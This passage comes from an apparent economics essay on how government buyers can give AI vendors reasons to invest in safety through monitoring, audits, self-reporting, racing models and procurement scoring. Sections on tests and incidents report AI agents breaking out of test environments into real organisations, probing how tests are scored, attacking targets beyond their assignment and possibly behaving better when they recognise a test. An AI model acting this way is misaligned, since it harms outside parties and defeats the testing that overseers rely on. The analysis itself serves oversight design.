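The same problem exists inside a single company. Tirole points out that a car buyer doesn't know which engineer built the car, so the buyer's opinion of the brand gives that engineer little reason to work carefully unless the manufacturer notices poor work and fires people for it. An AI vendor may likewise care a great deal about its reputation while a team under pressure to meet a launch date cares mainly about the launch. In that case, the vendor's concern for its reputation will improve safety only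 if managers can see which tests the team skipped and hold the team responsible.

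## How much does better monitoring help, and how do vendors game it?

A buyer can pay for better monitoring instead of a large rent. In the running example, the renewal rule requires a rent of 3.2 a year because a careless vendor gets a bad signal only 15% of the time. Suppose auditors examine the vendor's test records and servers every year and raise that chance to 45%, while a careful vendor still gets a false alarm 5% of the time. A bad signal then has to cost the vendor only 5, down from 20, and the necessary rent falls to 0.8.

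| Monitoring | Bad signal if careful | Bad signal if careless | Loss needed | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5% | 15% | 20 | 3.2 |
| Yearly audits | 5% | 45% | 5 | 0.8 |
| Yearly audits, more false alarms | 15% | 45% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Very thorough audits | 5% | 75% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Rare incidents only | 1% | 3% | 100 | 12.1 |

The audits in the second row save the buyer 2.4 a year in rent, so they are worth buying if they cost less than that. Very thorough audits save only about another 0.3, so most of the gain comes from auditing at all. In the last row, careless vendors still fail three times as often as careful ones, as in the running example, but the rent is almost four times as high because failures are so rare.

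Better monitoring also makes feasible some options that noise had ruled out. A vendor with assets of 10 can pay a penalty of 5, but not one of 20. The buyer could also let three vendors compete for each contract, since future auctions were worth 7.5 to each of them in the earlier example.

Fewer false alarms also reduce the rent, though by less, and a careful vendor then loses the contract less often. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022), an employer chooses both how to monitor a worker and when to dismiss them. If the employer wants the worker to exert effort throughout, the best monitoring produces rare but informative bad news, and the employer dismisses the worker as soon as it arrives. The bad news becomes rarer and more precise as the relationship goes on.

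### When to inspect

A vendor that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, for instance by hiring testers the month before and letting them go the month after. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when an inspector should announce its visits. They adapt Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model of reputation so that the public learns a firm's quality only when an inspector visits and publishes the result. The firm earns more when the public thinks well of it, so it works to maintain its quality only if it expects an inspection soon enough.

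A firm is rewarded for an improvement only if it lasts until the next inspection, so the firm discounts the reward for both the wait and the chance that quality changes first. Suppose effort is worthwhile if the discounted reward is at least half its full value. With interest at 10% and an average of one chance per year for quality to change, scheduled inspections must come about every seven and a half months, or 1.6 times a year. If inspections are equally likely on any day, an average of 1.1 a year is enough.

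Scheduled inspections cost more than random ones here because the incentive is weakest just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. The inspector has to visit often enough to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle, whereas random visits keep it constant.

The answer changes if the inspector also needs the information for its own decisions, such as whether to keep using a product. It should then wait between inspections, because there is little to learn right after one. If information is the main concern, Varas and colleagues find that the inspector should visit on fixed dates. If both concerns matter, it should leave a firm alone for a set period after each visit, inspect some firms when the period ends, and inspect the rest at random times after that. Their typical examples are restaurant hygiene checks for random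 inspection and aircraft checks, which come after a set number of flight hours, for scheduled inspection.

An agency has the most to learn about an AI vendor when a new model arrives. It could schedule a review for each major release and make unannounced checks in between. Surprise matters less if auditors can reconstruct what the vendor did months ago, because the vendor can't fill gaps in old test logs at the last minute.

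Varas and colleagues assume that the inspector can commit to its policy. An agency that trusts its vendor will be tempted to skip the next inspection to save money, and a vendor that foresees this has less reason to be careful. They suggest that an inspector responsible for many firms could promise to visit a fixed share of them each period, because outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise.

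A government with few AI experts would probably do best to inspect the vendors it most suspects, on randomly chosen dates. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at some industrial plants, assigning the extra visits by lottery. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator's inspectors chose where to go, they visited the plants they thought dirtiest up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. In simulations based on the experiment, these targeted visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

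### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can also conceal what it finds. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes another experiment that the same researchers ran alongside the inspections. Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit, and the plants choose and pay their auditors. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

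Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but independent engineers who repeated the readings found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they showed compliance without standing out. Across all pollutants, 44% of the independent readings broke the limits, and the rate auditors reported was 29 percentage points lower, which means they left out about two thirds of the violations.

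The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the 473 plants. They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

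Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest firms. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits.

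Because the plants received all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Without the repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still sell a good report, and without the lottery, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Some false reporting continued despite the changes.

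An AI vendor that hires its own assessor creates the same conflict of interest. If auditors in the running example hid two thirds of what they found, a careless vendor's chance of a bad signal would fall from 45% to 25%, and the necessary rent would double from 0.8 to 1.6. A government could avoid much of this by collecting the fees from vendors and choosing the auditors itself. Repeat checks would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, because two honest teams may disagree about how easily a model can be made to misbehave, while two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney.

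### What vendors write about themselves

Asking vendors about their products is cheaper than auditing them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies in the United States, gives vendors a form called the AI FactSheet with 23 open questions. Kuehnert and colleagues collected the 39 forms vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale designed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group. The scale measures how much relevant information an answer contains, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true.

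Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. They did worse on training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Most of the vendors that gave no performance results still named a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so an agency couldn't compare two products. Some vendors answered the performance question by writing about time saved, and several left the question on responsible AI blank or supplied a broken link.

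The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, and vendors told the researchers they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors. The coalition's own review mainly checks that the form is complete, so a careless vendor can write much the same answers as a careful one. In the renewal condition, the gap between careful and careless vendors is then close to zero, and no rent is large enough to make up for that.

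Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation. If a vendor claims to control bias through human review, for example, the agency can at least ask about that review. The researchers also advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone.

A buyer can make such claims more informative by checking some of them and punishing false ones. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how often to check when people may exaggerate to get a larger payment. Suppose an agency pays 5 to a vendor that claims to have tested thoroughly and 3 to one that admits to basic testing. If an audit always exposes a false claim and the vendor then loses 10, the agency needs to audit only 20% of the claims of thorough testing. If the vendor can lose only 5, the agency must audit 40%. It never needs to audit a vendor that claims only basic testing.

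In the model, higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the auditor. Given the paper's assumptions about how people respond, the auditor also gains nothing by waiting to see everyone's claims before deciding how many to check. But the model's audits make no mistakes. If an AI auditor sometimes misjudged honest vendors, a very high penalty would be much less attractive.

### Why vendors hide their failures

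So far, the buyer has received its signals automatically. In practice, the vendor often learns of a failure first and decides whether to report it. Suppose half of the bad signals in the running example would stay hidden unless the vendor reported them. If the buyer drops the vendor after every failure it hears about, the vendor will keep quiet, because reporting a failure always ends the contract and silence ends it only half the time. If the buyer forgives every reported failure, the vendor will report them all but has no reason to prevent them.

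A better rule punishes a reported failure slightly less than the vendor would expect to lose by hiding it. In this case, the buyer would drop the vendor after just under half of reported failures and always drop a vendor it caught hiding one. The necessary rent is about 5.4 a year, the same as if the buyer had no reporting rule and caught half the failures itself. So the reduced penalty doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful, and the buyer now hears about every failure.

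Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of self-reporting schemes. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect the people who report themselves. Those people also bear less risk because they face a definite penalty instead of an uncertain one. A government buyer could get the second advantage by replacing the chance of dismissal with a fixed deduction from the next year's price.

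The buyer controls only part of what a vendor loses by reporting a failure. If the report becomes public, the vendor may also lose other customers, so the buyer has to reduce its own penalty further or keep the report confidential. Vendors may also avoid looking for failures so that they have nothing to report. The buyer can discourage this by treating a failure that surfaces some other way as hidden if ordinary monitoring would have caught it.

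Self-reporting also affects when to inspect. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study an inspector who wants a firm to comply with the rules and to admit when it doesn't. They find that inspections on fixed dates achieve the most compliance, whereas Varas and colleagues recommend random visits to provide incentives. The inspector suspends visits while the firm admits to a problem, since it would learn nothing by checking an admission.

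### Tests that a model or its vendor can beat

Unlike a chimney, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the earlier test of difficult cases, careful vendors passed 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, so a bonus of 4 was enough and left a rent of 1.6. Suppose a model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well enough to pass. Careful vendors now pass 95% of the time and careless ones 70%, so the bonus has to double to 8, and the rent rises to 5.6.

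This can happen without any dishonesty by the vendor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After a brief independent investigation, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked (METR 2026). This is evidence that models can try to learn how a test grades them, but it doesn't establish that they behave more safely when they think someone is watching. A buyer can guard against that possibility by comparing test results with records of the system's ordinary use.

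Vendors can also make a good test much less useful by taking it a few times and publishing only the best result. If a careless vendor takes the test of difficult cases five times, it has a 92% chance of reporting a pass, while a careful vendor is almost certain to report one. The necessary bonus therefore rises from 4 to about 26. These figures assume that the five attempts are independent.

The way a test is run also affects the score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI, reported that the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with additional software features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI described the test as saturated. Both scores were accurate, and a buyer could compare them because the foundation published them together. For safety tests, an agency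 could fix the conditions in advance and require the vendor to hand over every result, including those from abandoned attempts.

*Fairness Theatre* shows that numbers can improve without anyone cherry-picking them. It tested six methods for making a student early warning system fairer, using 168,550 records from an Ontario college. The methods adjusted the system's outputs but not the model itself, as a college that buys such a system would have to. They moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already better off. A college that watched only its fairness scores could have believed that the problem was shrinking.

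Government testers can learn more if a developer gives them access to a model before release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra at that stage with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. An ordinary customer couldn't have run this test because customers get the model with its safeguards on. But the result describes what the model tends to do without those safeguards, so a developer might have worked hard on them and still produced this figure.

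### When several vendors have the same kind of incident

The break-in at Hugging Face wasn't the only such case. Later in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Two competing developers had thus let models under test reach other organisations' systems.

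Economists call a cause that affects several firms at once a common shock. Here the shock may have been that models had become capable enough to escape test environments that used to contain them. If so, a buyer should draw a weaker conclusion about either company. Suppose that, in a year when models improve unexpectedly, a careful vendor has a 50% chance of an incident and a careless one 60%. An incident then lowers the buyer's confidence that a vendor is careful from 50% to about 45%, instead of to 25% as in the running example.

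As with two vendors that share a model, buyers shouldn't excuse every shared failure, because then no company would gain by being the first to improve its test environments. A common shock also affects some companies more than others, since a developer that had expected its models to improve might have isolated its tests better.

These incidents are also hard to interpret because they happened during safety-relevant testing. Demanding tests are part of safety effort, and a company that never ran them couldn't have had this kind of accident. Similarly, a company that didn't read its logs would find fewer problems. An agency that only counted incidents would therefore reward the company that tested least.

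An incident still proves that a particular safeguard failed, in these cases the barrier between a test and the outside world. To learn about effort, the buyer has to ask what the company did to check that barrier, whether anyone had warned about it, and how quickly staff noticed the failure. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of its tests. That delay could mean that the company was slow to notice, that it was slow to report, or that it had only just gone back through its old records, and the last would count in its favour.

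## What changes when vendors want more than the government's money?

The vendor in the running example has one customer and cares only about profit. The largest AI developers sell mostly to companies and individuals and compete to have the most capable model, and some describe safety as part of their mission. The renewal condition needs three more terms to account for these differences.

L now stands only for what the vendor loses in other markets after a bad signal. G is the competitive gain from skipping safety effort, such as the extra sales from an earlier release. The last term, μ, is what the vendor would pay to avoid neglecting safety even if nobody ever found out. Effort pays if

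(β − α)(δV + L) ≥ c + G − μ.

The left side is the expected loss from skipping the effort, and the right side is the gain. V is still the value of holding the government contract.

| What the vendor cares about | Contract value it must have at stake (δV) | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| The contract only | 20 | 3.2 |
| Also other markets (L = 15) | 5 | 0.8 |
| Also a competitive gain (G = 3) | 50 | 8.1 |
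| Both L = 15 and G = 3 | 35 | 5.6 |
| Also safety itself (μ = 1) | 10 | 1.6 |

A vendor that skips the effort is certain to get G, the gain from an earlier release, but its chance of suffering the commercial loss L rises by only 10 percentage points. A gain of 1 therefore offsets a potential loss of 10. A vendor with μ = 2 and no competitive gain would make the effort without any rent.

The 0.8 in the second row applies only if the vendor's other business is at risk whether or not the vendor works for the government. If only the government work creates that risk, false alarms cost the vendor another 0.75 a year on average, and the necessary rent is about 1.6.

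Commercial customers can punish a failure only if they hear about it and know whose fault it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A vendor whose chatbot wrongly tells thousands of residents they don't qualify for benefits might never lose a private customer over it. G arises because, as the report also notes, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

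Commercial work can also replace a lost government contract. If the vendor with L = 15 could make up three quarters of the lost profit that way, the necessary rent would return to 3.2, the same as if it had no commercial reputation to protect.

### When capability work crowds out safety work

Capability and safety work compete for the same engineers and computing power. Rewarding measurable work tends to draw effort away from work that is hard to measure, which is known as the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate it with schools that pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will spend less time on curiosity and writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, improved her rating by giving students the answers.

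Suppose an AI vendor chooses an amount of capability work a and an amount of safety work s, at a cost of

½(a² + s²) + 0.5as.

The last term means that doing more of one makes the other more expensive. The vendor receives p for each unit of capability work and q for each unit of safety work, counting everything it gains from contracts, reputation and its own satisfaction. It increases each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

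a + 0.5s = p and s + 0.5a = q, so s = (q − 0.5p)/0.75.

If the rewards for safety work and capability work are both 0.6, the vendor does 0.4 of each. If commercial demand then doubles the reward for capability to 1.2, safety work falls to zero and capability work rises to 1.2, even though the reward for safety hasn't changed. To bring safety work back to 0.4, its reward would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

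Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a buyer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. Only the second works if nobody can measure the task at all. Suppose a unit of safety work and a unit of capability work are each worth 1 to the buyer, but the reward for safety is fixed at 0.6. The capability reward that creates the most value, net of the vendor's costs, is then 0.8 rather than 1. An agency could apply this by paying less for new features or high benchmark scores, but it can't reduce what commercial customers pay for them.

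In the extreme case, the buyer should pay a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose job is worthless without care, which the client can't measure. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to focus only on speed, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the client can measure delays. This assumes that people like work up to a point and will do some without a bonus. That is plausible for a safety researcher but less so for a company with investors.

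Another remedy is to separate the tasks. In their model, an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A government could similarly buy a system from a developer and hire its own testers. Their analysis also implies that an employer should restrict outside work most when the work it pays for is hard to measure. An agency could require a named safety team to work only on its system during the contract, though it could hardly stop the company from launching other products.

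Safety work and capability work don't always compete. If the last term in the cost were −0.5as, each would make the other cheaper, and doubling the capability reward would raise safety work from 1.2 to 1.6. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably probably fits this case, but an extra month of testing before a launch doesn't. A vendor under commercial pressure might therefore do plenty of that research but little extra testing.

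### Racing for a lead

G can be very large if the first company to reach some level of capability gains a lasting advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winning team's AI is safe with a probability equal to that team's level of precautions, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

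Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and no team knows even its own. If every team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, two teams will each take half of the possible precautions, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If they think a rival's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, two teams will take full precautions, but with five teams the risk is still 60%.

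When the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, they become more reckless, and the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The weaker a team is, the fewer precautions it takes, because the danger of its own AI matters to it only if it wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in behavioural research, and cites earlier contests in which people took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took nearly everything. A buyer that cuts a struggling developer's share after a bad signal could therefore make the developer less careful, if the cut also sets it back in the race.

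*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race among three companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this race, a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, so each company bears only part of the risk it creates. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

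| Who sets the speed | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that maximizes their joint value | 69 months | 6% |

The table shows how much a race for a prize can add to a risk that the companies, acting together, would have strong reasons to avoid. It can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because the first row comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit that scenario.

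Gan's most relevant result for a buyer is that a safety requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe, but by less than it would if the companies kept their original speed. The same is true when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the chance from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but each month of delay now prevents less harm, so the companies race faster and the chance falls only to 66%. If a rule instead raises the share of computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies put all the rest into capability research, and the chance falls to about 54%.

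Customers have no direct influence on these companies, because Gan leaves sales revenue during the race out of their goals. A real developer needs that revenue to pay for computing power, so a large buyer has some influence. But a buyer that helps another developer reach the front could make the race worse. In Gan's main calculations, the risk is 53% with two companies racing, 75% with three and 81% with four.

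In some models, companies race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens when the market for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks, exceeds a critical size. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same when the winner takes nearly everything, and calculates how much of the prize the winner would have to share to prevent it. A government that promised some business to every careful developer, regardless of who was ahead, would share a small part of the prize.

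### Vendors with a mission

Some suppliers care about the work itself. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) study organisations such as schools and charities whose workers share their mission. They find that when workers' and organisations' missions match well, organisations have less need for bonuses and are more productive.

A small version of their model shows why. Suppose success is worth 1 to the buyer, and achieving it with probability e costs the vendor ½e². The vendor can't pay penalties. If the vendor cares only about money, the buyer's best bonus for success is 0.5, and the vendor succeeds half the time. If the vendor also values success at 0.4 for its own reasons, the best bonus is only 0.3, and the vendor succeeds 70% of the time.

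The buyer has to know which kind of vendor it has, though. In the running example, a vendor with μ = 1 needs a rent of only 1.6, so a margin of 3.6 is enough to make it careful. A vendor with μ = 0 would accept the same contract but skip the effort. A lower price therefore doesn't screen out vendors that lack the mission. A vendor may also lose some of its commitment when its managers change or its investors want faster growth.

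A mission can even weaken safety. If a developer's managers sincerely believe that AI will go badly unless a careful company like theirs stays in the lead, they may see a delay as a danger to the public as well as a loss of sales, so their mission increases G. Such a company resembles the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues that regard a rival's success as a disaster, and those teams take the fewest precautions.

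The vendor's mission may also conflict with the buyer's, as in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over how the military may use the company's models. A vendor whose mission would lead it to test thoroughly without any reward might refuse some of the government's work for the same reason.

### How one vendor's goals affect the others

In practice, a vendor's competitive gain depends on what its rivals do, though we have treated it as fixed so far. Suppose two vendors work for the same buyer, and each can gain 3 by skipping safety effort if its rival also skips it, because customers won't wait for the slower product. If the rival makes the effort, skipping it brings only 0.5. With these numbers, a vendor needs a rent of about 4.0 to make the effort when its rival does, and 8.1 when its rival doesn't.

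At any rent between those figures, there are two equilibria. Either both vendors are careful or both cut corners, depending on what each expects the other to do. A buyer that pays each vendor a rent of 5 could get either result with identical contracts.

One vendor's goals can determine which of these happens. If one has μ = 2, it will be careful at a rent of 5 whatever its rival does. The rival knows this, so it no longer fears losing customers to a faster competitor, and it is careful too. The buyer gets safety effort from a vendor that doesn't care about safety, without raising the rent to 8.1. A vendor that cares only about the lead has the opposite effect. If it would gain 3 by cutting corners whatever its rival does, it will cut them, and its rival will follow.

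One vendor's caution can give another a reason to rush. This happens at a rent of 5 if rushing brings 3 against a careful rival, because the faster vendor has the market to itself for a while, but only 0.5 against a rival that is also rushing.

Gan finds that when one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but extra speed also raises those chances by more than it did before. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a buyer can't assume that one responsible vendor will make the others more responsible.

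*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how restraint can last between two companies that care only about profit. Each company continually chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leader gets ahead of that research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both race and 5% when both keep pace with safety research. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both companies earn more on average when both keep pace.

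Even so, the companies may not hold back, since each might still gain by pulling ahead. The main result compares two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both companies always race. In the second, companies that are level keep pace with safety research, while a company that falls behind races to catch up and the leader may pause. Only the first pattern is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only the second when it is high. In between, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both favour restraint.

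Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they release them, because rivals then respond too late to stop a cheater from building a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes races more dangerous, because teams choose their precautions only once and knowing that a rival is close only tells them how much they need to risk. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the information to respond to each other over time. Their model is probably the better guide for a buyer with long-term vendors. If so, governments could help by requiring vendors to report what their unreleased models can do.

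A buyer could also set the same testing period for all its vendors, so that none loses government sales by waiting. Vendors would still gain from rushing their commercial products, so one that sold the government a separate model would keep rushing the model it sells to the public.

### Several buyers who want different things

A vendor with several customers has to divide its effort among their demands. Economists call this common agency, a name that goes back to Bernheim and Whinston (1986). Each buyer chooses its own payments and ignores their effect on what the other buyers receive.

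Suppose the vendor divides its effort between capability and safety, commercial customers value a unit of capability work at 1, and the government values a unit of safety work at 1. If each chooses the per-unit payment that is best for it, both pay about 0.67, and the vendor does 0.44 units of each kind of work. Now suppose capability becomes worth 3 per unit to commercial customers. They raise their payment to 1.73. The government raises its own to 0.93 but gets only 0.09 units of safety work. To get back to 0.44, it would have to pay 1.20 per unit, more than the 1 that a unit is worth to it.

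Buyers who want the same thing would instead each rather let the others pay for it. Suppose ten agencies use one model, and safety work costs the vendor 2 however many customers it has. If all ten agree to leave the vendor after a bad signal, each has to provide only a tenth of the necessary rent, or 0.32. But an agency that pays nothing extra still gets the safer model. One central contract for all ten would prevent this free-riding.

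The same problem can arise between a developer and the companies that build on its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) studies a market with one developer and several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. An accident, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, loses the travel agency money or damages its reputation but doesn't directly harm the developer.

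The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies decide how much safety training to add, then compete for customers. More training data makes accidents less likely, with diminishing returns. The developer's training helps every company, though it may suit a company's needs less well than the company's own training.

In this economic model, the developer gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer AI system. But it keeps only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as its customers and charges them a subscription, so it keeps half of what they gain. If the usefulness of its training grows with the square root of what it spends, and customers still add training of their own, it invests a quarter of the amount that would maximize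 total profits. The customers would be better off jointly paying the developer to invest more, but each negotiates separately.

Competition gives companies a reason to invest in safety, because one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Each company therefore generally invests more than would maximize the industry's profits. But competition also reduces companies' profits, so more competition doesn't always increase total investment. Government agencies don't compete for residents in this way, though their contractors do compete for contracts.

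Tsoy's model also suggests that an agency should test the system it will actually use and not rely on standards for the underlying AI model. Suppose each company wants 10 units of safety in total and the developer provides 6, so the company adds 4. If a new rule makes the developer provide 9, the company adds only 1, and the total is still 10. The rule makes the product safer only if it requires the developer to provide more than 10. A requirement of 12 for the finished product raises the total unless it makes the product too expensive to sell.

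Tsoy's analysis covers frequent, less serious errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that there is only one developer, that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and that the companies know before they negotiate how much the developer has invested. If the companies couldn't see the investment, they would have less reason to pay for it, and the developer would probably invest even less.

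### How much influence a government can buy

In 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI was taking in nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion at the end of July. Both figures are unconfirmed, and both are extrapolated to a full year from a recent period. If they are roughly right, the full $200 million is about 0.3% of either company's yearly revenue, or about a day's worth.

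As a rough estimate, using the running example's probabilities and discount factor, each dollar of yearly rent can motivate about 62 cents of safety effort a year. Suppose a developer received $200 million a year, which is more than these contracts promise, and a fifth of that was rent. It would have about $250 million at stake, enough to motivate safety effort costing up to $25 million a year.

That might pay for a good team to test and secure the government's own system, but it wouldn't determine when the company releases its next major model. If an early release brought in an extra 1% of OpenAI's yearly revenue, G would be about $700 million. At the same share of rent, the government would have to buy about $5.6 billion a year from OpenAI alone to outweigh that. The US military could afford this, but it would have to spend 28 times the 2025 ceiling every year.

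A small vendor with $5 million in revenue, $3 million of it from a government contract, would lose most of its business if it lost the contract. Governments therefore have more financial influence over small companies that adapt other firms' models than over the developers of those models.

A government can offer large developers things they want besides money, such as official approval that private customers trust. If losing that approval would cost a developer $700 million in sales, the threat could motivate safety effort costing up to $70 million a year, nearly three times as much as the contract could. But a careful developer would also expect to lose $35 million a year to false alarms, so approval would have to bring in at least that much, and the tests behind it would have to be good.

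Governments also know things that companies can't easily find out, such as classified details about weapons or foreign hackers. Sharing this with a developer's testers makes their work cheaper and more effective, which lowers c. Free testing by government experts before a release does the same. Governments can also help with power supplies and building permits for data centres, which developers may value more than a small contract. Such help motivates safety effort only if the developer would lose it after a bad signal, but a government can't easily take back a permit once the data centre is running.

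## Has any buyer improved safety by these means?

The best field evidence comes from Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. Acea hires contractors for the dangerous work of maintaining its power grid. In 2007, after some fatal accidents, it decided to rate them on quality and safety and to count the ratings when it awarded later contracts. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues followed the contractors for ten years in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2023). The research team was not fully independent, because it had helped to design parts of the scheme.

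The contracts already included penalties for poor work, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were inefficient. However, it held auctions often, and it could give careful contractors a better chance of winning the next one without going to court.

### How Acea rated its contractors

Acea's engineers drew up a list of 136 items that an inspector could mark as compliant or not, and gave each a weight from 2 to 10. Protective equipment and a fence around the site each counted 10, for example, while paintwork counted 2. Every week, Acea picked work sites at random and sent three engineers, picked at random from a group of 12, to inspect each one. An average inspection covered 34 items, because many applied only to certain jobs. A contractor's rating was the weighted share of items it had passed over the previous 12 months.

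Until then, price alone had decided who won a contract. Under the new rule, the bidder with the highest score would win:

score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × rating.

The discount is the percentage by which a bid undercuts the reserve price that Acea publishes for the job. A contractor rated 90% beats one rated 25% unless the second offers a discount nearly 22 percentage points larger, or about €108,000 on a job with a reserve price of €500,000. A newcomer, or a firm with fewer than seven inspections in the past year, would receive the average rating of the bidders in that auction.

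Inspections with the new list began on 16 October 2007, but Acea told contractors only that it was modernising its audits. It revealed the plan on 20 December and held four more meetings over the next 13 months, where it told each firm its own rating and showed everyone how the ratings were distributed. No auction used the ratings until May 2010, so contractors spent more than two years building them up before they counted.

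### How the contractors responded

Compliance across the whole list rose from 25% before the announcement to more than 80% before the first rated auction, then settled at around 90%. The table gives the average share of items passed in five of the inspection categories.

| Items | Before the announcement | After it, before rated auctions | During rated auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
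| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
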